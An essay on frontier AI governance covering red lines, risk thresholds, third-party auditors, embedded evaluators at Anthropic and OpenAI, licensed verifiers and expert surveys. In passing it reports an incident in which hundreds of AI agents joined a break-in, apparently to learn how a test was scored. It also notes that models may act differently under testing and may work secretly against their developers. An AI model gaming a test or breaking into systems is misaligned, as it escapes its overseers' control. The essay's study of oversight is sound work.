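Critics can fairly question whether a few dozen scientists had the right to decide what humanity will tolerate. The organisers invited the people who signed in Beijing. Most were computer scientists, and some ran companies with an interest in where the limits were set, such as Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI. Their list has no red line on mass surveillance or child safety, which are both among the Global Call's examples.

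The scientists say they only propose red lines. Bengio, in a report carried by Today in the Markets, described the Beijing lines as ones that "governments around the world should impose". Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, similarly argues that scientists can determine which capabilities need testing, what evidence a developer should produce and how outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. Even with verification, deciding where the red lines go remains political.

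This answers the complaint about the mandate if states really do make the choice. They would themselves have to define "substantially" in the red line on weapons, rather than leave that to a technical committee. One route is through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which answers to its member states and has begun listing ways AI could help people misuse chemistry. Its experts would be interpreting a ban that governments have already adopted.

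Leaving adoption to states also affects which red lines they adopt. The Global Call's organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which governments can agree, and see this as an advantage. The agreement between Biden and Xi required neither side to give up anything it wanted, whereas a limit on cyberattack capability would now apply to a model that an American company has already released. States will find it easiest to ban capabilities that no developer is close to, and the longer they negotiate, the fewer of those will be left.

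## Auditors and licensed verification organisations as outside checkers

The Beijing scientists, the EU's code of practice and the FRONTIER Act all rely on independent evaluators or auditors to find out whether a model is too dangerous. But their independence can vary widely, depending on who picks and pays them, how much they may see and what happens when they find a problem.

An invited evaluator tests a model at the developer's request. An auditor with deep access also examines internal records and unreleased models, and interviews staff. A licensed verification organisation is a private body that a government has approved to check whether developers meet publicly set safety outcomes.

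| Question | Invited evaluator | Auditor with deep access | Licensed verification organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | The developer or donors now, perhaps insurers or an industry levy later | The developer, as a customer |
| Who chooses? | The developer | The developer, ideally from accredited auditors on standard terms | The developer, from a list that the government has approved |
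| What may it see? | The model, and whatever else the developer offers | Internal documents, staff and unreleased models, with more access at higher levels of assurance | Whatever the licence and the contract provide for |
| What follows a failed check? | The developer decides, and the evaluator may publish if its contract allows | The board gets the full report, a regulator may too, and the public gets a summary | The developer goes without the verifier's approval and any legal protection that comes with it |

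### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the clearest statement of the industry's position, describes three possible jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Repeating tests is most useful when a model has fallen just short of a threshold. Someone reviewing the developer's reasoning might ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

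The first two jobs are real checks, but the third is not. A biologist who designs a test for a company's internal use may well improve the test, but people outside the company gain no new reason to believe the result.

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments complement a developer's internal processes and do not replace them. In its view, developers decide when and how much to involve assessors, and share "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum argues that model weights and training data need protection, that internal teams know their systems best, and that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. All three points are true, but assessors who receive only the information needed to answer a developer's question will struggle to tell whether it was the right question to ask.

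When outsiders test a model matters as much as what information they are given. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how well the company monitors its own systems, and models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

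After the break-in, the research groups METR and Redwood Research documented what had happened. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed method of investigating incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Testing a finished product could not have established this. But the investigators arrived after the damage was done, and they needed the company's cooperation.

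### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes routinely giving auditors deep, secure access to developers' non-public information. It defines frontier AI auditing as using that access for "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims and for evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of the 48 co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models and would probably get some of the auditing work.

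Brundage and colleagues surveyed existing assessments up to December 2025 and found large gaps. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access worked under confidential contracts, rarely for longer than a few weeks and often for only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Evaluators examined a model at one moment, although companies frequently change their systems without letting outsiders reassess them. They seldom examined how a company makes decisions or what it runs internally, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture.

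They also found that outsiders mostly measured what models could do and seldom verified companies' claims, partly because the companies had made few claims specific enough to verify. If a company's framework does not specify how much risk is too much, even an auditor with complete access cannot determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

An audit can also mislead readers about a company even when its findings about the system it examined are correct. The auditor might test a well-protected public product while the company runs a riskier version for its own staff, or the company might loosen a filter a week after the test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit has ruled out.

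| Level | What the auditor gets | What a reader may conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months, queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | The auditor found no glaring problem in the system it tested | Practice may differ from the company's documents, and other models may be riskier |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, internal documents, staff interviews, some monitoring | The company's own tests held up, and the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or deliberate concealment |
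| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous access to every model, and authority to examine anything | The findings are very likely true, and there are no large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification down to the computer hardware, and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to its limits even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

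Suppose the hypothetical developer, whose model needs safeguards that remove at least half of the risk it adds, reports that they remove 60%. After an AAL-1 audit, a reader would know that testers with limited time found nothing to contradict the claim. An AAL-2 auditor could have repeated the measurement and checked that the safeguards were switched on in the product. A reader would need an AAL-3 audit to have good reason to believe that the company was not also running a copy without safeguards.

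Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4. For a developer that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, $5 million a year would be about 0.3% of revenue. So for the largest companies the obstacles are technical readiness and willingness.

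Audits at the two levels closest to practice can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch a lie. This weakness is especially serious for thresholds, because a company that admits to crossing one may have to delay a product worth billions.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

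National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists four layers in the one-page accord: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the reports. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and doesn't specify who the auditors are or what they must test. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. Because the accord sets no risk threshold, a company whose controls work as intended could pass while tolerating a great deal of risk.

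The government may yet add to it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that Trump announced a new federal Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and that it is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator:

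- In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.
- METR is alone in the top tier. Staff may share information with it as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

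Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the removals were justified. This arrangement goes well beyond AAL-1 and resembles AAL-2. METR has the continuing presence that AAL-3 requires, but not the authority to examine everything.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish what it finds.

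OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four assessors' roles. METR will run two assessments focused on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to supplying expertise than to checking.

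These assessors will see far more than the public does, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees it can talk to. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or practical reasons, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo cannot be sure that OpenAI keeps to this, since it cannot see what is withheld. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers can at least adjust for them.

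Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and thinks it plausibly satisfies the accord, but not Altman's pledge. That seems right, since employees don't normally need approval to talk to colleagues.

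Auditors' access to staff also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would limit what auditors could learn from them.

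None of these assessors can stop a release. Public authorities can sue a company, and a court can then order it to hand over evidence, which no invited evaluator can do. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### Licensed verifiers and the market for checking

If a government wants the results of a check to have consequences, it can license the checkers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed doing this through "regulatory markets". Governments would set the goals of regulation and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators, which would compete for customers and work out how to meet those goals.

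Fathom, an American non-profit, has spent two years turning this idea into a design. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and developers opt in to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. Separate organisations would then build the model, test it and set the standard. Hadfield and Clark's version requires companies to take part, but Fathom's is voluntary, so a careless developer could stay out unless customers, insurers or courts gave it a reason to join.

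Fathom advocates this model, so its claim that government and industry are converging on independent verification deserves some caution. It takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, which removes one reason for bias.

The main attraction is that elected officials would decide how much risk to tolerate while specialists kept the tests up to date, a division of labour that defenders of legislation also want. Competition would also reward a verifier that improved on current methods, which have weaknesses. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a workshop it held in Paris in February 2026, notes for example that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge after hundreds of exchanges with a user.

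The design depends on the government stating outcomes precisely. Verifiers given an outcome such as "the model must not create unreasonable risk" would have to choose the tolerated level themselves, much as they would under the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks. They would only have to measure the risk if the outcome were "the model must not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack." Brundage and colleagues mention, without endorsing, the proposal that governments set a risk level and private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. They also observe that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards for an auditor to apply.

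### Too few people who can do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put Apollo's staff at 15 to 20. If Apollo has not grown since, the six people it has at OpenAI are at least 30% of its staff. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect both assessments.

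Even six people may be too few for one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He says Anthropic's comparison with banks works against it, because large banks are examined by whole teams using procedures established over decades.

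Supporters reply that demand will increase the supply of auditors. Large accounting or consulting firms could lead audits and subcontract the specialist work, academics could train as auditors, and software could do some of the monitoring. But participants in Fathom's workshop reported that demand for independent assurance was still weak and that investors were hesitant, so firms have little reason to train people until a law requires audits. If a law requires them too soon, unqualified auditors will do the work. The European code avoids that problem by making an exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator, but some models then go unchecked. A law that started with the few largest developers and a modest level of assurance would require less work from the available experts.

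### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when the audited company pays. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. An unfavourable audit would have put both fees at risk.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators not depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on one customer's audit fees, but it could lose a business partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the developers they assess. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic seems to conflict with that principle.

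Small specialist firms risk depending too much on one client. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and at least 11 to stay under 10%. There may not be that many developers willing to pay. Large firms can avoid this dependence, but they are more likely to have other business with the developers they audit.

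Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to fund audits, including an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers have a reason to want accurate estimates only of losses they would have to cover. Some are moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and no insurer could pay for a pandemic. A levy suits catastrophic risk better, especially if the regulator also assigns the auditors. Donations can fund non-profits in the meantime. Most of the money still comes from philanthropists and the AI companies, and Tom's Guide reported in October that Anthropic acknowledged that standards for funding evaluators remained unsettled.

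### Competition towards leniency

Fathom expects competition among verifiers to produce a "race to the top". But the verifiers' customers are developers, and a developer with a finished model wants approval, so competition could favour lenient verifiers instead.

Suppose two licensed verifiers check the model in the invented example, whose safeguards remove 40% of the added risk. The first estimates that without safeguards the model would raise the chance of an attack by 40%, so the remaining risk is 0.12 points and the model fails. The second estimates an increase of 30%, so the remaining risk is 0.09 points and the model passes. Both estimates could be honest, but if the developer hires the second verifier, the first has a commercial reason to lower its future estimates.

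A government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose approvals lead to harm, but this works only when harm is frequent enough to count. Suppose one verifier approves models that add 0.08 percentage points a year to the chance of an attack, and another approves models that add 0.4 points. Over ten years, the chance of an additional attack is about 0.8% under the first and 4% under the second. Most likely there is no additional attack in either case, so the regulator cannot tell which verifier is stricter. Outcomes would be a better guide for fraud or minor cyberattacks, which happen often.

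For catastrophes, someone has to check the verifiers' methods directly. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. This auditor would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials, and could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. AAL-2 audits cost $1 million or more, so repeating ten of them would use up the US testing center's entire $10 million budget. But few companies develop frontier models, so an overseer could check a large share of the audits at modest public expense.

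The overseer would need experts of its own. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, US regulators were letting Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Oversight has not fixed financial auditing either, since the accounting board's inspectors keep finding careless, box-ticking work.

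Some auditors want such rules too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and could gain from accreditation rules, but people in the trade evidently expect undercutting unless someone prevents it. The simplest remedy is for the regulator to choose the verifier, or at least to stop a developer from replacing one that has failed its model. Verifiers could then still compete for licences by offering better methods rather than by pleasing the developer.

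### Confidentiality

Giving auditors deep access creates risks. Thieves could steal a model's weights through an auditor's laptop, and a detailed report on a dangerous capability could help people misuse it. Other industries handle similar risks by having outsiders work on company premises and devices, or by splitting an audit so that nobody sees everything. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, METR works on company computers in company offices and cannot see Anthropic's most sensitive technical details. Researchers have also tried software that lets two parties run an evaluation without revealing their secrets to each other, but so far only on small systems.

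Protecting secrets from thieves is therefore largely a practical problem, but making confidential findings useful to the public is harder. When SecureBio publishes no criticism of Anthropic, readers cannot tell whether SecureBio found nothing wrong or did not get permission to publish. METR's right to publish without approval, and to comment on redactions, mostly solves this. Regulators could make those terms a condition of accreditation and receive the unredacted report themselves.

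Governments also have secrets, so a private auditor in the invented example could check the 40% and the 60% but would have to rely on the government for the 0.5% yearly chance of an attack. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues expect the highest level of assurance to need government involvement, perhaps with security clearances for the auditors.

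## Expert surveys on who should set and who should verify

Many people who argue for a particular setter or checker work for a body that would gain a role as a result. Surveys can show whether other specialists share their preferences. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report asking experts in autumn 2024 who should set thresholds and who should verify them, in what they describe as the first survey on the subject. The researchers came from GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford.

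### Who answered

The team invited 379 people. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, an informal group from government, business, universities and civil society, and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. After three deadline extensions, 166 people had taken part and 116 had finished.

Academics made up 25.9% of the participants who gave their sector, public officials 24.1%, people from companies 21.6% and people from civil society 20.7%. Almost a third of all participants lived in the United States, and most of the others whose countries the paper names lived in the UK or France.

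Some participants already had a stake in the debate. The 54 who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio; Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*; Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy; and employees of Google and Microsoft.

Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so an average of 1 means "somewhat agree". They could skip any statement. Between 126 and 128 people rated each statement about who should set thresholds, and 114 or 115 rated each one about who should check them.

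| Task | Who should do it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Stakeholder panels | 1.08 |
| Setting | Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Setting | Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Setting | AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Setting | AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| Checking | Accredited third parties | 1.28 |
| Checking | State actors | 0.89 |
| Checking | AI companies, by assessing their own systems | 0.79 |
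| Checking | Third-party auditors, accredited or not | 0.46 |

The paper's text and questionnaire are better sources for these results than its summary chart, which appears to put the verification heading above a different set of statements.

### Who should set thresholds

Of all 98 statements, participants disagreed most with the proposal that AI companies alone should set thresholds. They also opposed leaving the job to governments alone, though much less strongly. The only option they supported was a stakeholder panel. The questionnaire's example was a panel with members from governments, AI companies, universities, civil society and the people affected.

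The second-lowest score went to the statement that companies should set thresholds alone for now and governments should do so eventually. This resembles the advice of Koessler and colleagues. But the statement combined two claims, so someone who wanted governments to take over eventually but objected to companies acting alone in the meantime would have had to disagree with it. It also ruled out any role for outsiders in the interim, which Koessler and colleagues did not. The low score is therefore only weak evidence against letting companies set thresholds as a stopgap.

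Having governments and companies set thresholds together is the option closest to what American lawmakers have done. In the questionnaire's example, governments set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds within them. California's law similarly fixes how many deaths make a catastrophe and lets developers decide most of the rest. Participants gave this option an average of almost exactly zero, which more likely reflects indifference than a deep split. The option was not among the five statements that divided participants most, which had standard deviations between 0.90 and 0.97, so at most about a fifth of participants can have strongly agreed or strongly disagreed.

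Participants were also asked whose advice the setters should take. Academic and research institutions scored 1.43, civil society organisations 1.28, intergovernmental organisations 1.19, AI companies 1.12 and the people most affected by the risks 1.04. The general public came last, at 0.66. Some participants worried that members of the public, including those most at risk, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute usefully. That worry is reasonable when choosing a test for hazardous knowledge of biology, but less convincing when setting the tolerated level of risk, which is a value judgement.

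The experts seem to distrust a single setter mainly because it may act in its own interest. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds scored 1.54, the second-highest in the survey. It was not limited to companies, so it could also apply to governments. Participants also agreed, with a score of 1.44, that companies may play down risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

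Participants were less sure how to choose risk thresholds. Basing them on expert opinion scored 0.63, basing them on limits in other industries scored 0.61, and weighing costs against benefits scored 0.59. Participants were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, as a benchmark, although Britain's nuclear regulator once did so. A panel would therefore start without an agreed method.

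### Who should check them

The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored 1.56, and no other statement in the survey scored higher. The questionnaire defined this as giving outsiders the information they need to find out whether a model has passed a threshold. Schuett and colleagues add that nobody has worked out exactly what that information is, but they expect it to include details of the system, risk assessment results, the safeguards and the thresholds themselves.

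Accreditation made a large difference to participants' answers. A statement specifying accredited third parties scored 1.28, while one that allowed auditors with or without accreditation scored 0.46 and was among the five that divided participants most. Some may have supported the second statement because they thought any outside check was better than none, and others may have rejected it because it allowed unqualified auditors.

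This preference is hard to satisfy today. The FRONTIER Act and New York's S. 10373 would create licensed or accredited verifiers for frontier AI, but neither has passed. The specialist groups now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI therefore arguably fit the survey statement that experts liked least.

The score of 0.79 for companies checking their own systems looks surprisingly high beside the -1.43 they received for setting thresholds alone. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. The statement about setting thresholds included the word "solely", whereas experts who agreed that companies should assess their own systems could still want an accredited auditor to repeat the work.

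The 0.10 gap between state actors and companies is too small to mean much. Schuett and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was small. The participants were not a random sample of experts, but even if they had been, each average would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.17, given about 114 answers and a standard deviation of 0.9.

Experts also rated when to check a model. Checks before release scored 1.46, at regular intervals 1.41, on each new version 1.30, and during training 0.83. Since the Hugging Face break-in, experts might put more weight on the earlier stages.

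### What should follow a breach

Participants wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46) but did not want them to set thresholds alone. Schuett and colleagues admit that the survey statement on enforcement was ambiguous. Some participants may have read it as a claim about what kind of threshold is enforceable, and others as a call for new laws.

Support for halting a model depended on the type of threshold. Participants' agreement that a developer should pause development and release averaged 1.27 if its model crosses a red line, and 0.83 if the model passes a capability threshold and the developer cannot put adequate safeguards in place. For risk thresholds, the questionnaire included the statement that estimates were too unreliable to support a strict rule such as a ban on release. The average response was 0.00, so the experts as a group neither accepted nor rejected the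 statement.

The survey asked about safety institutes only indirectly, in its questions on whom a developer should tell. One option was an "independent public body", with the EU AI Office, the US Federal Trade Commission and an AI safety institute as examples. After a breach of a red line, telling such a body scored 1.35 and telling the government scored 1.26. For capability thresholds, the scores were 1.16 and 1.04. The differences are small, but participants also preferred the independent body for thresholds based on computing power. It is unclear how independent they thought these bodies were, since the AI Office is part of the European Commission.

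### How industry differed

Schuett and colleagues report the five statements on which company employees differed most from everyone else. The statement most relevant to oversight was that an independent public body should be told when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Company employees gave it an average rating of 0.5, and the others gave it 1.33. Company employees were also neutral about basing capability thresholds on a tolerated level of risk (-0.08), the method Koessler and colleagues recommend, whereas the others mildly supported it (0.70). The other three statements concerned the weaknesses of current tests, the use of computing power to pick out models for scrutiny, and separate thresholds for models whose weights anyone can download.

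None of the five is about who should set or check thresholds. This does not mean the sectors agreed on those questions, because the paper does not give separate scores for them.

The comparison may also include as few as 12 people from industry and 33 others. About 25 participants said they worked for companies, but every average reported for that group is a multiple of 1/12, and every average for the others is a multiple of 1/33. This suggests that the researchers compared only some of the participants.

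### What the survey cannot show

The survey grouped all government bodies together as one possible setter of thresholds. This could include a legislature, a minister, a nuclear-style regulator or a safety institute, which differ in how they answer to voters and how much they know. The score of -0.42 for governments alone therefore does not show whether participants would have accepted Parliament but rejected AISI, or the reverse. Standards bodies were not an option, and intergovernmental organisations appeared only as advisers.

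The questionnaire also did not specify how a stakeholder panel would reach a decision. When the researchers presented early results to an OECD expert group in November 2024, the OECD (2025) recorded a consensus on the importance of involving many stakeholders, but it is easier to agree on involving people than on giving them the final decision. If some panel members would let a model add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack and others would accept 0.2, they could vote, keep talking until they agreed, or send both figures to a minister. The questionnaire did not specify who would choose the members either, which would probably affect the threshold as much as the voting rule.

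The NRC, for example, consulted widely on its nuclear safety goals but made the final decision itself. An expert who admired that process could have classed it as a panel or as government acting alone, and so could have given government acting alone a high or a low score.

The example panel also included AI companies, which brings back the conflict of interest that participants worried about. Participants seem to have wanted companies to take part without letting them decide. Whether a panel can achieve that depends on how many seats the companies get and how much the other members depend on them for information.

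The statements about who should set thresholds also referred to thresholds in general. A participant might have wanted a panel to choose the tolerated level of risk and a technical committee to choose the test scores that represent it, but could give only one rating. Elsewhere the survey distinguished between risk thresholds, capability thresholds, red lines and compute thresholds, so the researchers could have asked who should set each kind.

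Schuett and colleagues did not ask participants whether thresholds are a good tool, or for which dangers, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are a good tool. Some participants doubted this in their written comments because methods for measuring risk are so poor, and four thought the survey's format did not suit people who disagreed with its assumptions.

The experts also answered before the EU published its code of practice, California's law took effect and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Their answers show which arrangements they found plausible when nearly all of those arrangements were still proposals.

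### The public consultation and the Paris session

The researchers also wanted to hear from people the survey might have missed. In July 2024 the OECD's *Seeking your views public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* put six open questions to anyone willing to log in and write an answer. By the 1 October deadline, 45 people had replied.

The respondents to the OECD's consultation were not representative of the public. The OECD advertised it on its website, by email and on LinkedIn, and those who replied included Bengio and Lennart Heim, an expert on compute thresholds at RAND. Eleven respondents recommended *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, more than any other publication.

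Participants were asked what strategies "governments or companies" could use to set thresholds, but not directly who should set them. The wording implied that one of the two would do it. Even so, 12 participants stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation. Participants hoped that involving different groups would prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency meant to regulate it.

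Five of the 45 volunteers surveyed wanted outside evaluation, through licences or certificates, for models that pass a threshold. Two argued that companies should be formally responsible for assessing their own models. More people called for continuous monitoring (15) and for accountability or legal liability (13). Because the volunteers were answering open questions, these counts show which ideas came up but don't measure support, since someone who didn't mention licensing may still have favoured it.

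In February 2025, the UK institute and the OECD brought together a smaller group as part of a scientific conference held alongside the Paris AI summit. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists experts from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU AI Office and the non-profits Humane Intelligence and SaferAI, along with people from the nuclear and aviation industries.

Participants called for governments, developers, civil society, academia and the public to keep working together on setting thresholds. They also wanted a mixed group because developers' frameworks tend to cover the same dangers of weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, and they warned of groupthink. People with different expertise and responsibilities might prioritize other risks, as they did at the Berkeley workshop.

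The session's participants agreed on who should contribute, but the published account does not say who should make the final decision. It lists building consensus between AI specialists and experts from other fields as an open question. It also records no votes and attributes no views to individuals, so readers cannot tell whether the participants from Google DeepMind and Meta supported the call as firmly as the others.

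### The claim that most experts want third parties to set thresholds

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, the Berkeley proposal, reports that 51–78% of surveyed experts agreed that third parties need to set thresholds. The figure comes from a survey by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, in which they asked experts a different question.

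Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. Under one measure, "intolerable risk thresholds", a third party would set the thresholds, and companies would have to prepare to halt development and release immediately after a breach. Between 51% and 78% agreed that this measure would reduce risk, depending on the kind.

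The experts were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. They could therefore agree that a measure would work under those conditions while doubting that the conditions would ever hold. Uuk and colleagues warn that experts who agreed did not necessarily want the measure adopted, because the survey did not ask about costs.

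The experts also could not compare different setters, because the list contained no version in which companies or a stakeholder panel set the thresholds. Some of those who agreed may just have liked the idea of a mandatory halt. Measures inside companies received about as much support. Board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams, which the survey grouped together, received between 59% and 79%.

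The description gave a standards organisation and a regulator as examples of a third party, so an expert who wanted the government to set thresholds had good reason to agree. Readers of the Berkeley paper could easily take the result as support for private or non-profit setters, because "third party" usually excludes the state in writing on audits.

Before the main survey, Uuk and colleagues asked 15 people attending a conference in California to rate an earlier list of 37 measures. Intolerable risk thresholds were rated highest, although that version did not specify who would set them. One participant commented that they would be "effective if identified by legitimate 3rd parties", which is a little direct evidence, from one person, on who should set them. The main survey's description included a third party.

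The Berkeley paper also reports that almost 97% of the experts thought an immediate halt technically feasible. Participants judged each measure as a whole and could mark it infeasible if they thought the science too immature. About two of the 76 did so for thresholds. In written comments, several doubted that companies facing competition would stop after a breach. Others expected thresholds to work better for weapons and infrastructure than for discrimination or harm to democracy, where limits are harder to define.

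The study offers better support for outside checking. Between 62% and 87% of experts agreed that audits by outsiders before release would reduce risk, and almost two-thirds included such audits in the ten measures they would combine. Support was similar, at 63–83%, for having outsiders assess how a company tests for dangerous capabilities. The auditors could be governments or independent bodies. Some experts preferred independent bodies because they thought governments might lack AI expertise. These answers relied on the same optimistic assumptions, and several experts worried about conflicts of interest and rubber-stamping.

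Industry had little input into any of these results. About 52 of the 303 experts whom Uuk and colleagues approached (17.2%) came from companies, and only six of them completed the survey. The researchers ran it in August, and 29 other people started but did not finish.

The two surveys also share at least four named participants, including Heim and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, and GovAI researchers worked on both. Both found strong support for outside checking, but that agreement would be more persuasive if it came from two separate groups of experts.
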